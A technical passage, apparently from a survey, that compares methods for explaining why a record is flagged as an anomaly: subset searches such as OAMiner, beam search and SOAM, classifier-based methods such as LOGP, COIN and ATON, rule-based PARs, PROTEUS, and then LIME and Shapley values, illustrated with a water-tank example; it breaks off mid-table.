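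This kind of pruning doesn't work with an unbiased score. It needs a score that never falls for any record when a feature is added. On uniform data, an unbiased score has the same average for every subset of features, so if no record's score falls, none can rise either. Each record would then score the same in a subset as in any larger one that contains it.

### OAMiner: a complete search by rank

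OAMiner, the program by Duan and colleagues, uses the density rank, which can rise or fall when a feature is added. It still finds every correct answer up to the size limit. A subset is a correct answer if no other subset gives the record a better rank and no smaller subset inside it gives the same rank.

OAMiner puts the features in a fixed order and extends a subset only with features that come later in that order. If the order is Level, Pump, Valve, Temperature, it can add Pump to {Level} but not Level to {Pump}. Each subset therefore appears exactly once, and the subsets form a tree. OAMiner follows each branch to its end before trying the next. It orders the features by the record's rank in each feature alone, best first, because finding a good rank early makes the pruning more effective.

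OAMiner uses two pruning rules. One of them applies when the record ranks 1st in a subset of features. OAMiner then skips every larger subset that contains those features, because none can give the record a better rank and a tie would be redundant.

The other rule relies on the quasi-density, the sum of neighbours' contributions that OAMiner uses for ranking. Adding a feature multiplies each contribution by a number no greater than 1, so a record's quasi-density can only fall or stay the same. For each branch, OAMiner calculates a lower bound on the query's quasi-density in the rest of the branch. Any other record already below this bound is a competitor and will rank ahead of the query throughout the branch. If the query's best rank so far is 3rd and the branch has three competitors, the query can rank no higher than 4th there, so OAMiner skips the rest of the branch.

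OAMiner therefore depends on a biased quantity, the quasi-density, as much as HOS-Miner depends on one. But OAMiner uses it only to rule out subsets, and compares the remaining subsets by rank.

OAMiner also saves work inside each subset. Distant records contribute almost nothing to a density, so it can put upper and lower bounds on a record's density by counting the record's near neighbours. These bounds are often enough to decide whether that record or the query has the lower density. OAMiner abandons a subset as soon as the query's rank there is worse than its best rank so far.

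The search is still slow. With subsets of up to five features, Duan and colleagues needed about 4.2 seconds per record for 220 basketball guards with 20 statistics each, and about 58 seconds for 194 breast cancer records with 33 features. The breast cancer search took nearly 14 times as long per record, with 13 times as many subsets to search (284,273 against 21,699). Two datasets are limited evidence, but the pruning seems to make the search faster without changing how quickly the running time grows as features are added.

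A complete search can also return too many answers. In the breast cancer data, OAMiner found an average of 43 equally good subsets per record, and 2,478 for one record. Raising the limit from five features to six increased the average to 243.

The same thing happens when the right answer is known. Duan and colleagues used the ten-feature dataset with 19 planted outliers, on which a plain search by density rank does badly. For each query, they removed the other outliers planted in the same features. In 18 of the 19 cases, the query then ranked 1st in the planted subset and OAMiner returned that subset. This supports the idea that the outliers had kept one another from ranking first. But in 7 of the 18 cases, OAMiner also returned other subsets. In similar datasets with 20 to 50 features, it returned the planted subset alone for just 1 of 190 outliers, and along with others for 180. Some of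 the extra subsets may be genuine, but with so many possible subsets, a record is likely to rank first in a few by chance.

### Beam search

Vinh and colleagues give up the guarantee of completeness. Their search builds subsets up from small ones and keeps only a fixed number at each size, called the beam width:

1. Score every single feature and show the user any in which the record is already abnormal. The user can remove these from the data.
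2. Score every pair of features.
3. Keep the 100 best pairs, extend each of them by every other feature in turn, and score the resulting triples.
4. Keep the 100 best triples and extend them in the same way, and so on up to the size limit.

With 30 features and a limit of five, this takes at most 30 + 435 + 100 × 28 + 100 × 27 + 100 × 26 = 8,565 scores, about a twentieth of the exhaustive search. The true number is usually lower because different pairs can lead to the same triple.

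| Features | All subsets | Subsets of up to five features | Beam of width 100, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | 637 | 637 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 174,436 | 8,565 |
| 100 | about 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 79,375,495 | 34,150 |

Vinh and colleagues tried beam widths from 10 to 200 on a dataset with 75 features and planted outliers. For most scores, the accuracy of the explanations levelled off at a width of about 100. With the density rank, accuracy fell slightly as the beam widened. A wider beam finds subsets that score at least as well, so here the better-scoring subsets were less accurate explanations. This is a problem with the density rank itself, and a better search would lower accuracy further.

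### Features that are abnormal on their own

Scoring the single features first saves time and also finds what Vinh and colleagues call trivial outlying features. A feature is trivial in this sense if the record's score in that feature alone is among the most extreme, for example in the top 0.5 per cent of all records. "Trivial" here means easy to find, and such a feature may well be the most useful thing to tell an analyst.

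But if it stays in the data, it can dominate the results. Suppose the tank record also had a temperature of 90 degrees. Eight of the 15 subsets include temperature, and the record would be far from all the others in each of those eight. An operator reading down the list might see temperature eight times before reaching {Level, Pump, Valve}.

Vinh and colleagues tested an exhaustive search by density rank on the Vowel dataset, which has 990 records and ten features. They scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, picked a record at random and raised its value in feature 1 to 1.1. The search returned feature 1 alone, followed by combinations of feature 1 with other features. Other subsets, such as {3, 6, 9}, where the record ranked 63rd, appeared only after they removed feature 1.

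OAMiner's conditions for a correct answer remove the repeats, but they also exclude subsets in which the record ranks high but not at its best. If the tank record ranks 1st on temperature, OAMiner returns only subsets in which it also ranks 1st, so it would leave out {Level, Pump, Valve} if the record ranked 2nd there.

To see how common trivial outlying features are, Vinh and colleagues used KDD Cup 99, a dataset of network connections. Researchers often use it for anomaly detection, although critics say it doesn't reflect real conditions. Vinh and colleagues took 100,000 normal records and 18,049 attacks of 40 types, each with 38 features, and set the threshold at the top 0.5 per cent. They compared the isolation path with the local outlier factor because the density rank and Z-score were too slow for a dataset this large.

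| | Isolation path | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a trivial outlying feature | 6,166 (34.2%) | 29.6% |
| Normal records with a trivial outlying feature | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Time to score all records in all features | 120 seconds | 2,524 seconds |

From these figures, about 60 per cent of the records found to have a trivial outlying feature using the isolation path were attacks, compared with about 28 per cent using the local outlier factor. Many of the features also made sense. Most password-guessing attacks stood out for their number of failed logins. Most "process table" attacks, which tie up a server by holding connections open, stood out for the length of the connection.

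The local outlier factor missed the failed logins. Vinh and colleagues explain that when many similar attacks form a dense cluster, each record looks normal compared with its neighbours. The isolation path uses small samples, which thin out the cluster.

Some of the other two-thirds of the attacks may also have been abnormal in a single feature. The top 0.5 per cent of 118,049 records is about 590 records per feature, so if an attack type has thousands of records, most of them cannot qualify on the same feature unless they tie.

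### An anomaly that no pair reveals

Beam search assumes that a subset in which the record is very abnormal contains a smaller subset in which it is at least somewhat abnormal, but this can be false.

Suppose a dataset has three features, each 0 or 1, and every record has an even number of 1s. Only the combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur, all equally often. The query is 111. It looks ordinary in any single feature, because half of all records have a 1 there. It also looks ordinary in any pair of features, because a quarter of all records have 1s in both, which is as common as any other combination in that pair. But no record has a 1 in all three features, so the query is as abnormal as possible in the triple.

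If these three features are in a dataset of 30, beam search will score the triple only if at least one of its three pairs is among the 100 kept out of 435. If all the pairs look equally ordinary and the choice among them is random, the chance of this is about 54 per cent. With 100 features, it is about 6 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, because pairs in which the record happens to look slightly odd will take up places in the beam.

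OAMiner would find the triple because its pruning never discards a correct answer. HOS-Miner would also find it with a suitable threshold, because the query has exact matches in every pair of features but none in the triple.

Vinh and colleagues illustrate this problem with a query at the centre of a sphere whose surface holds all the other data. The query looks normal in any smaller set of features. They consider such cases "somewhat artificial" and expect that if a subset explains the anomaly well, the query will show some sign of being abnormal in at least one smaller subset.

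The water tank example suggests that they are often right. If the level is recorded only as high or low, there are eight combinations of level, pump and valve, and only one is forbidden. Suppose the other seven are equally common. A high level with the pump on then occurs in one-seventh of the records, while each of the other three combinations of level and pump occurs in two-sevenths. The pair isn't abnormal, but it is half as common as each alternative, and beam search can use that difference as a clue. In the even-number example, such differences cancel out exactly, so beam search doesn't have this clue.

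### SOAM: one model for every subset

Lüdtke, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt explain in *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (2022) how SOAM gets the density of any subset of features from a single fitted model. They published the method at a conference as *Outlying aspect mining via sum-product networks* (2023).

A sum-product network builds a complicated probability distribution from simple ones. Each leaf at the bottom of the network usually gives the distribution of a single feature. A product node multiplies distributions over different features, which treats those features as independent. A sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same features, which allows different groups of records to have different distributions.

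The even-number data needs one sum node with four product nodes below it, one for each combination, each with weight 1/4. In the product node for 110, the leaves give probability 1 to feature 1 being 1, feature 2 being 1 and feature 3 being 0. For the query 111, every product node contains at least one leaf with probability 0, so the total is 0.

Setting all of a feature's leaves to 1 removes it from the calculation. This is correct because the probabilities of a feature's possible values add up to 1. If feature 3 is left out, the product node for 110 gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, the others still give 0, and the total is 1/4. If feature 2 is left out as well, two of the four product nodes give 1, and the total is 1/2. These totals are the correct probabilities for the remaining pair and the remaining single feature. Each takes one pass through the network, and the time doesn't depend on the number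 of records or the size of the subset.

A network that can represent a pattern may still fail to learn it from data. The learning algorithm that Lüdtke and colleagues use tests features for independence and adds a product node wherever it finds independent features. Any two features in the even-number data are independent, so a pairwise test would separate all three, and the fitted network would give the query a probability of 1/8, the same as every other combination.

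Because large subsets take no more computation to score than small ones, SOAM can also search in the opposite direction. Backward elimination starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal leaves the record least probable. For 100 features, this takes about 5,000 scores. The idea is that a record that is abnormal in some subset can look entirely normal when features are taken away, but not when more are added.

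Both directions produce a best subset for each size. SOAM then chooses among the sizes by looking for a sudden drop in the logarithm of the record's density from one size to the next, and returns the smallest subset that comes after such a drop. This avoids the computation that Z-scores require. During the search, SOAM compares raw densities only between subsets of equal size. This avoids the bias towards larger subsets but doesn't correct for differences in the features' scales, so the features need to be put on a common scale first.

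Lüdtke and colleagues tested SOAM on 21 synthetic datasets. Each outlier stands out in a planted subset of two to five features, but not in any smaller part of that subset. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of returned features that belong to the planted subset with the share of the planted subset that was returned, and equals 1 for a perfect explanation.

| Features | SOAM, forward beam search | SOAM, backward elimination | SiNNE | ATON |
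|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.68 | did not finish | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.61 | did not finish | 0.15 |

The two SOAM columns are the most informative because they use the same model and score and differ only in the direction of the search. With 100 features, forward search gets less than half the F1 score of backward elimination, so most of its errors come from the search. The comparison somewhat disadvantages beam search, because the beam width was only 10, and Vinh and colleagues had found that results improved up to a width of about 100.

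With few features, the order reverses. Lüdtke and colleagues also used nine real datasets, each reduced to at most ten features and labelled in three ways, which gave 27 tests. Forward search did better than all three competing methods in 17 of them, and its average F1 score was 0.64, compared with 0.56 for backward elimination and 0.61 for ATON. The labels counted as correct whichever subset of features gave the record the highest score under one of three other detectors, so the results measure agreement with those detectors.

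### When one subset is not enough

SOAM returns a single subset, but a record can be abnormal in more than one way. One outlier in the ten-feature synthetic dataset was planted in both {0, 1} and {6, 7}. OAMiner returned both pairs, along with three other subsets. Backward elimination could not have returned both, because each subset it considers is contained in the previous one, and neither pair contains the other.

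The data as a whole can also be spread over several subspaces. Researchers have called this the "multiple views" effect since at least 2012, and *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Matteucci et al., 2025) gives it a mathematical form. In the paper's simplest example, no single subset of features describes all the records, because some vary only in features 1 and 2 and have a 0 in feature 3, while the rest vary only in feature 3 and have 0s in the other two.

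The V-GAN method trains a neural network to produce random selections of features. It sets the unselected features to 0, and the training makes the distribution of the altered data as similar as possible to that of the original. In the example, the network should select {1, 2} for one share of the records and {3} for the rest. V-GAN recovered both subsets and their shares, which two earlier search methods failed to do. On 42 real datasets, detectors using V-GAN's subsets also found outliers significantly better than detectors using features chosen by competing methods.

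V-GAN describes the whole dataset and doesn't explain individual records, but its example shows the problem with giving only one explanation. A record with non-zero values in all three features belongs to neither group. It stands out in {1, 3} because no other record has non-zero values in both, and in {2, 3} for the same reason. Both pairs are correct explanations and equally small, but an analyst who sees only {1, 3} has no reason to check feature 2.

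## Finding the responsible features by learning instead of searching

In the even-number data, where every record has an even number of 1s in three features, a search that builds up from pairs can miss the query 111, but a linear classifier can separate it from the records in one step. Such a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Weights of 1 and a threshold of 2.5 are enough, because 111 adds up to 3 and no record adds up to more than 2. The weights also serve as an explanation, since the features the classifier relies on get large weights.

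Several methods train a model to tell the flagged record apart from normal records, then read the responsible features off the model. *Scalable Outlying-Inlying Aspects Discovery via Feature Ranking* describes this as turning outlying aspect mining into ordinary feature selection, with the query as one class and the rest of the data as the other. The training data is awkward because the query's class has only one member.

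### A cloud of synthetic points

Micenkova and colleagues fill up the small class with synthetic points. Vinh and colleagues describe the procedure in detail:

1. Scale every feature to between 0 and 1.
2. For the normal class, take the record's k nearest neighbours in the full set of features, plus k random records from the rest of the data.
3. For the outlier class, draw 2k synthetic points from a normal distribution centred on the flagged record.
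4. Find the features that best separate the two classes.

The synthetic points have the same standard deviation in every feature:

$$\lambda=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}\cdot \text{(distance from the record to its } k\text{-th nearest neighbour)}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and Micenkova and colleagues found that k = 35 and α = 0.35 worked well. The squared distance of a synthetic point from the record averages $d\lambda^2$, so dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps a typical point about 0.35 times as far from the record as the 35th neighbour, however many features there are.

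The last step can use the lasso, a linear model with a penalty on the total size of its weights. The penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero weights form the explanation.

Vinh and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that a record's neighbours in the full set of features may not be its neighbours in the subset that matters. They drew 1,000 points from a normal distribution and compared each query's 35 nearest neighbours in all the features with its 35 nearest in three random features. The overlap shrank steadily as the full set grew towards 50 features. If the water tank record also had 50 readings from elsewhere in the plant, its nearest neighbours would mostly be records that matched it on those readings, whatever the tank was doing. If nearly all of these neighbours happened to have an open valve, the classifier could separate the record by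 its closed valve alone, even though closed valves are common in the data. The 35 random records reduce this risk, but they can easily miss a small group of normal records that is close to the query in the chosen subset.

Their other objection is that the synthetic cloud can overlap normal data. Suppose a record has 30 features and its 35th neighbour is 1.5 away, which gives λ ≈ 0.096, and that in some pair of features the record lies 0.1 away from a very tight cluster. The pair is a good explanation, because the record is clearly outside the cluster. But the cluster is only about one standard deviation from the centre of the cloud, so many synthetic points fall in or beyond it, and the classifier may reject the pair because it separates the classes poorly.

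Vinh and some of the same colleagues had earlier kept the whole dataset as the normal class. This avoids depending on neighbours in the full set, but scales less well to large datasets.

### LOGP: projecting the record away from its neighbours

LOGP, the method by Dang and colleagues, needs no synthetic points. It looks for one or a few directions along which the record lies far from its neighbours while the neighbours stay close together. A direction is again a set of weights, one for each feature, and projecting a record onto it means taking the weighted sum of its feature values. *Local Outlier Detection with Interpretation*, an earlier paper by Dang, Micenková and colleagues, also introduced a method that learns a subspace to separate an outlier from its neighbours.

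Write $y_i$ for the projected position of the record and $y_p$, $y_q$ for those of its neighbours. Apart from constant factors, LOGP maximises

$$\sum_p \lVert y_i-y_p\rVert^2K_{ip}-\sum_p\sum_q\lVert y_p-y_q\rVert^2K_{pq}$$

where $K$ is larger for pairs that were close together in the original data. The first sum rewards distance between the record and its neighbours, and the second penalises pulling the neighbours apart. A constraint fixes the scale, since otherwise stretching the data could raise the total without limit, and a further penalty keeps the weights small. The problem then has an exact solution by standard matrix algebra (the directions are eigenvectors), so LOGP always finds the best projection by its own measure.

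To turn the leading direction into a list of features, LOGP sorts the weights by absolute size and looks for a gap at least twice as large as the average gap before it. If there is no such gap, it keeps the largest weights that together make up 80 per cent of the total. Feng's illustrative weights for the tank record fall in even steps from 0.4 for the valve to 0.1 for the temperature, so the 80 per cent rule would apply and keep the valve, the level and the pump.

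In the face photographs, each of the 960 pixels is a feature. LOGP selected 68 pixels, mostly around the eyes, for the picture with glasses, and 43 for the picture with an unusual expression. Another collection had 177 photographs, and Dang and colleagues had labelled only those with sunglasses as outliers. LOGP also gave a high score to a picture without sunglasses, and the selected pixels showed that the cause was a person in a white T-shirt in the background. This is a false alarm according to the labels, although the explanation is correct about the data.

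LOGP both detects anomalies and explains them. When it explains its own alerts, the explanation comes from its internals. Vinh and colleagues point out that it can also explain any record of interest. If another detector flagged the record, the same weights are a data-only explanation. Their objection about neighbours applies in both cases, because LOGP finds neighbours using all the features.

Dang and colleagues also assume that a straight boundary can separate an outlier from its neighbours. The assumption fails for a record at the centre of a ring of its neighbours, because any straight line leaves some of them on the record's side.

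### COIN: a classifier for each nearby cluster

In *Contextual Outlier Interpretation*, Liu, Shin and Hu (2017) handle a record with neighbours on several sides by separating it from one group of neighbours at a time. Their example is an image that lies between handwritten 2s and 5s. It differs from the 2s in some strokes and from the 5s in others, so comparing it with both groups at once would mix the two sets of differences.

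Their method, COIN, works as follows:

1. Find the flagged record's nearest normal records, which form its context. In the experiments this was 8 per cent of the neighbours.
2. Divide the context into clusters and drop any cluster with 3 per cent of the context or less.
3. Create synthetic outliers around the record, within half the distance to the normal records.
4. For each cluster, train a linear classifier to separate the synthetic outliers from the cluster. The classifier is a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, and a limit on the sum of the absolute weights keeps most of them at zero.
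5. Combine the weights from all the clusters into one score for each feature.

The score for feature $m$ is

$$s(m)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_l |C_l|\,\frac{|w_l(m)|}{\gamma_l(m)}$$

where $|C|$ is the size of the context, $|C_l|$ the size of cluster $l$, and $w_l(m)$ the weight of the feature in that cluster's classifier. The divisor $\gamma_l(m)$ is the typical gap between neighbouring records in that feature, so a weight counts for more where the normal records are close together.

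Suppose the context of the tank record has 100 readings in three clusters. In 50 readings, the tank is full, the pump is on and the valve is open. In 30, the tank is full, the pump is off and the valve is closed. In the other 20, the pump is on and the valve is closed, but the tank is much emptier. Each cluster differs from the record in exactly one feature. If each classifier gives that feature a score of 1, the combined scores are just the clusters' shares of the readings: 0.5 for the valve, 0.3 for the pump and 0.2 for the level. The level is just as necessary to the anomaly as the valve, but it scores lower because fewer neighbours differ in it.

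Choosing half the distance in step 3 partly addresses the objection about overlap. It keeps the synthetic points away from the normal records in the full set of features, but points far apart in the full set can still be close together in a subset.

COIN also gives the record an outlierness score, based on its distance from each classifier's boundary. Liu and colleagues evaluated this score by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random true outlier scores higher than a random normal record. On synthetic data where each outlier was close to only one cluster, COIN reached an AUC of 0.78 and the lasso method 0.71. Where outliers were close to several clusters, COIN reached 0.93 and the lasso method 0.63. This result supports handling the clusters separately, although the isolation path, which doesn't divide the context, reached 0.91 on the same data.

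A user can also tell COIN which features matter and in which direction. On Twitter, spammers can easily gain followers by following one another, but changing the share of their tweets that are automated takes work. A user can give the automated share more weight and specify that only high values are suspicious. When Liu and colleagues put more weight on features that are hard to fake, the score ranked spammers higher. But a score weighted this way measures how much an account resembles the user's idea of a spammer, as well as how abnormal it is.

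COIN uses the detector only for its list of flagged records, although Liu and colleagues present it as recovering the decision function behind the detector. COIN assumes that the detector would also flag all the synthetic points, without running the detector to check. If the detector had flagged the tank record on temperature alone, as in the winter example, COIN could still list the valve, the pump and the level as responsible.

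### ATON: comparing records in threes

Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Outlier Detection*, criticise both classifier methods for their dependence on synthetic points. If the points are poor, so is the explanation. They add that a powerful classifier may separate the classes well even in a badly chosen subset of features. Their own method, ATON, trains a small neural network for each flagged record, using only real records:

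1. Take 30 random normal records and the flagged record's 30 nearest normal neighbours. Combining each random record with each neighbour and adding the flagged record gives 900 triplets.
2. Convert every record into 64 new features, each a weighted sum of the original ones. The network learns these weights.
3. Pass each triplet through a second part of the network, which gives every new feature an attention value between 0 and 1. Average the values over all the triplets.
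4. Multiply the new features by their attention values, and measure how well the flagged record stands apart from the normal ones.
5. Adjust the network to improve the separation, and repeat.

For a flagged record $o$, a random normal record $m$ and a normal neighbour $n$, the main part of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\max\big(\text{dist}(m,n)-\text{dist}(m,o)+e,\;0\big)$$

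The loss is zero when the flagged record is at least the margin $e$ further from $m$ than the neighbour is. For example, if the neighbour is 2 units from $m$ and the margin is 1, a flagged record 2.5 units from $m$ gives a loss of 0.5, and one 3 or more units away gives no loss.

This alone would let the network ignore some abnormal features, as long as the others separated the record well enough. ATON therefore repeats the comparison with the attention reversed, so that a value of 0.9 becomes 0.1. On the features that originally received little attention, the flagged record should be no further from $m$ than the neighbour is, and any difference between the two distances adds to the loss. The original comparison has a weight of 0.8 in the loss, and the reversed one has a weight of 0.2.

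The attention values apply to the 64 new features, which an analyst can't interpret directly, so ATON converts them into weights on the original features. It multiplies an original feature's absolute weight in each new feature by that new feature's attention value, then adds up the products. To get a subset, ATON takes the fewest features whose combined weight exceeds a share $\sqrt{2/D}$ of the total, where $D$ is the number of original features. For the four tank features, the threshold is about 0.707. The valve and the level together have 0.7, just under the threshold, so the pump stays in the explanation.

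ATON takes only half of its normal records from the full-space neighbourhood, so the objection about neighbours should apply less to it than to LOGP or COIN.

### What a list of weights leaves out

All these methods avoid scoring subsets one by one, and they usually produce a single answer. Vinh and colleagues consider the single answer their main drawback, because an analyst who wants alternative subsets can't get a ranked list. For the synthetic outlier planted in both {0, 1} and {6, 7}, even high weights on all four features wouldn't show that they form two separate pairs.

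Weights also don't show interactions between features. High weights for the level, the pump and the valve could mean that each reading is strange by itself, or that only the combination is. ATON may learn how features relate but lose that information when it converts to absolute values. For example, one of its new features could be the difference between two original features and another could be their sum, but after the conversion both give equal weight to the two originals.

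Feature selection also tends to drop duplicates. Suppose the tank has two level sensors that normally agree. A classifier needs only one of them, and adding the other can make it less accurate. Vinh and colleagues point out that redundancy need not make an explanation harder to understand. It can help an operator, since a high reading on both sensors suggests that the tank is full, while a high reading on only one suggests a broken sensor.

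The operator can't tell from a weight of 0.4 for the valve that the valve should be open. *Explaining Outliers and Anomalous Groups via Subspace Density Contrastive Loss* presents a method that supplies this kind of information by adding possible "repairs", which are changes that would make the outlier normal.

### PARs: rules that the record breaks

Feng learns rules from normal behaviour and uses them to give the expected value. Each rule, called a predicate-based association rule (PAR), has one or more conditions on the left and a single condition on the right, as in "level above 10 and pump on → valve open". A record breaks the rule if it meets the conditions on the left but not the one on the right.

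PARs first builds the conditions, or predicates. For a feature with a few fixed values, such as the pump, it makes each common value a predicate and joins rare values with "or". It divides numeric features into intervals. To find where to cut, it trains decision trees to predict each feature from the numeric ones and collects the points where the trees split the data. It gives priority to the cuts that most reduce uncertainty about another feature, and rejects any cut that would leave too few records in an interval.

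Suppose the plant has 1,000 past readings from the tank:

| Level | Pump | Valve open | Valve closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | On | 198 | 2 |
| Above 10 | Off | 102 | 98 |
| 10 or below | On | 50 | 250 |
| 10 or below | Off | 50 | 250 |

The valve is open in 40 per cent of all readings, 75 per cent of those above level 10, and 17 per cent of the rest. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Splitting the readings at level 10 reduces the entropy of the valve's state from 0.97 bits to an average of 0.71, so this would be a good split for a tree that predicts the valve's state.

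PARs then finds frequent combinations of predicates and turns them into rules. A rule's support is the share of all records that meet every condition on both its left and right sides. Its confidence is the share of records meeting the left side that also meet the right. Feng requires confidence above 90 per cent and, for a dataset of this size, support above 1 per cent.

The combination of high level, running pump and open valve occurs in 198 readings, so its support is 19.8 per cent. It gives three possible rules with two conditions on the left. "Level above 10 and pump on → valve open" holds in 198 of 200 cases, a confidence of 99 per cent. "Level above 10 and valve open → pump on" holds in only 198 of 300 cases, and "pump on and valve open → level above 10" in 198 of 248, so neither qualifies. The shorter rule "level above 10 → valve open" also fails, at 75 per cent. This leaves the first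 rule, which is the one Feng gives for the tank.

When a detector flags a record, PARs goes down a sorted list of rules and returns the first few that the record breaks. With support *s*, confidence *c*, and minimum values θ and γ, the sorting score is

$$\frac{s-\theta}{1-\theta}+5\cdot\frac{c-\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The factor of 5 makes confidence matter much more than support. In the made-up data, the tank record breaks three rules with two conditions on the left:

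| Rule | Support | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump on, valve closed → level 10 or below | 25.0% | 99.2% | 4.85 |
| Level above 10, pump on → valve open | 19.8% | 99.0% | 4.69 |
| Level above 10, valve closed → pump off | 9.8% | 98.0% | 4.09 |

All three rules forbid the same combination, but each has a different feature on the right. Feng argues that a PAR improves on other explanations because the feature on the right is the suspect. Here, however, the top rule points to the level, and it ranks first only because the plant often fills a fairly empty tank with the valve closed. The ranking reflects how often the plant is in each state, and can't show which part has failed. An operator would do better to read the three rules as one statement about three features.

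In three examples that Feng selected from a real water-treatment testbed, the top rules identified the parts labelled as faulty. Under one plausible rule, a certain valve should be in state 1 when the level in a tank is above about 811. Another rule applies only when four conditions hold, including a pressure between 188.16 and 189.43, and looks more like a regularity in the data than a rule about how the plant works.

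PARs can also return nothing, unlike the search methods that always report a best subset. Feng tested PARs on anomalies flagged by an isolation forest and an autoencoder on 17 datasets. On average, they found a broken rule for 91 per cent of the true anomalies and 73 per cent of the false alarms. The lowest figure for true anomalies was 43 per cent, on a dataset with only three features, which allows few rules relating one feature to another. On datasets with more than 20 features, nearly every false alarm also broke some rule, so a broken rule is at best weak evidence that the alert was right.

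Feng compares PARs with Anchors, a query-based method that looks for a few conditions under which the detector almost always gives the same answer, whatever the other features are. For the tank record, an anchor would be "if the level is above 10, the pump is on and the valve is closed, the detector flags the record". To measure accuracy, Feng took the rules that explained one anomaly and used them to detect other anomalies in unseen data:

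| | Anchors | PARs |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per anomaly | 25.71 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| Precision | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| F1 score | 0.23 | 0.42 |

PARs is faster because it learns its rules once and then looks them up, while Anchors has to run the detector on many altered copies of each new record. PARs also had the higher F1 score on 12 of the 17 datasets, with Anchors higher on four and one tie, but this difference is harder to interpret. Feng used five PARs for each anomaly but only one anchor, and five rules can cover more anomalies than one. The methods also have different aims, since an anchor describes what the detector does and a PAR describes what normal records do.

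### PROTEUS: one set of features for all the anomalies

An analyst with 200 alerts may not want a separate explanation for each. PROTEUS, the method in *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies*, looks for one set of at most ten features that explains all of a detector's anomalies. It trains a second model, called a surrogate, to reproduce the detector's decisions from those features alone.

The detector first labels every record as normal or anomalous. Since anomalies are rare, PROTEUS adds slightly altered copies of them. It runs the detector on each copy and keeps only those flagged as anomalous, which makes it a query-based method. Micenkova and colleagues instead assume that points near an outlier are also outliers. PROTEUS then tries many combinations of feature selection, classifier and settings, training 90,003 models, and keeps the combination that best predicts the detector's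 labels on records left out of training.

With so many attempts, the best result will be partly due to luck, so PROTEUS corrects its estimate downwards. It also keeps each anomaly together with its altered copies when it splits the data for testing. Otherwise the surrogate could train on a copy and then appear to predict the original.

The result is a small set of features, a model that can label new records, and an estimate of how closely that model follows the detector. The estimate is an AUC calculated against the detector's labels, so it doesn't measure whether those labels are correct. No other method in this section provides such an estimate.

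On synthetic data with five relevant features and up to 95 irrelevant ones, the surrogates' average AUC on held-out records was at least 0.96 for the three detectors tested. This is encouraging but rests on only about three anomalies, because the dataset has ten among its 867 records and the test used 30 per cent of the data. On a real dataset of heart recordings, padded with noise to 2,570 features, the average AUC was at least 0.8.

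A shared explanation is less specific about each record. Some of the synthetic anomalies are abnormal in a pair of features and others in a different set of three. PROTEUS is designed to return all five, which is correct for the group, but an analyst looking at one alert still has to find out which of the five made that record abnormal. The surrogate may also be a complicated classifier, in which case the list of features doesn't show how they combine or which values would be normal.

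*On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* also proposes using the surrogate to catch the detector's mistakes. On three real datasets, when only the detector flagged a record, the record was normal about half the time. When only the surrogate flagged a record, it was a true anomaly about 18 per cent of the time. Rechecking records on which the two disagree may therefore be useful, especially for finding false alarms. But for an engineer who wants to know how the detector behaves, every disagreement is an error in the explanation, even when the surrogate is right about the record.

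## Explaining an anomaly by querying the detector

A method that only compares the water tank record with other data can't show that the winter detector flagged it on temperature alone. Someone who can run the detector can find this out by changing one feature at a time in a copy of the record and checking how the score changes.

Changing one feature at a time can also mislead. Suppose a detector checks the temperature and the valve separately and uses the higher result as its score. If a record fails both checks equally badly, correcting either feature alone leaves the score unchanged, so both features look irrelevant. LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients probe the detector more thoroughly.

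All three can explain any function that turns a record into a number. *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) points out that LIME expects a function that outputs probabilities, which anomaly detectors usually don't produce, and applies LIME to an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead.

A detector with two features is enough to show how the methods work. Suppose the tank has two level sensors that normally agree, and the anomaly score is the squared difference between their readings:

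$$e(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$$

One record has readings of 5 and 1, so its score is 16. At least one sensor must be wrong, but the detector has no information about which.

### LIME: the slope of the score

LIME makes many altered copies of the record, runs the detector on each, and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$\min_{w_0,\,w}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(e(z)-w_0-w^{\top}z\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the record $x$, $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to $x$, and the weights $w$ are the explanation. LIME usually adds a lasso penalty so that most weights are zero.

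If the changes are small, the weights are the slopes of the score at the record. For the two sensors they are 8 and −8, so raising the first reading by 0.1 raises the score by about 0.8, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by about 0.8. LIME can also assign weights to conditions, such as "Level>10" and "Valve=Close" in Feng's table for the tank record.

The size of the changes matters. An isolation forest's score moves in steps, because changing a reading affects the score only if the reading crosses a cut point. If the altered copies are all very close to the record, they may all get the same score, in which case every weight will be zero.

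### Shapley values: a share for each feature

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the gains of a group among its members. For an anomaly score, the members are the features, and the gain $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ keep the record's values. The other features get replacement values, called a baseline. The calculation puts in the record's values one feature at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each feature causes. For feature $i$, this average is

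$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(B_\pi\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(B_\pi\big)\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $\pi$ is one of the $n!$ possible orders, and $B_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order. With a baseline of 0 for both sensors, the calculation needs four scores:

| Features with the record's values | Input to the detector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 |
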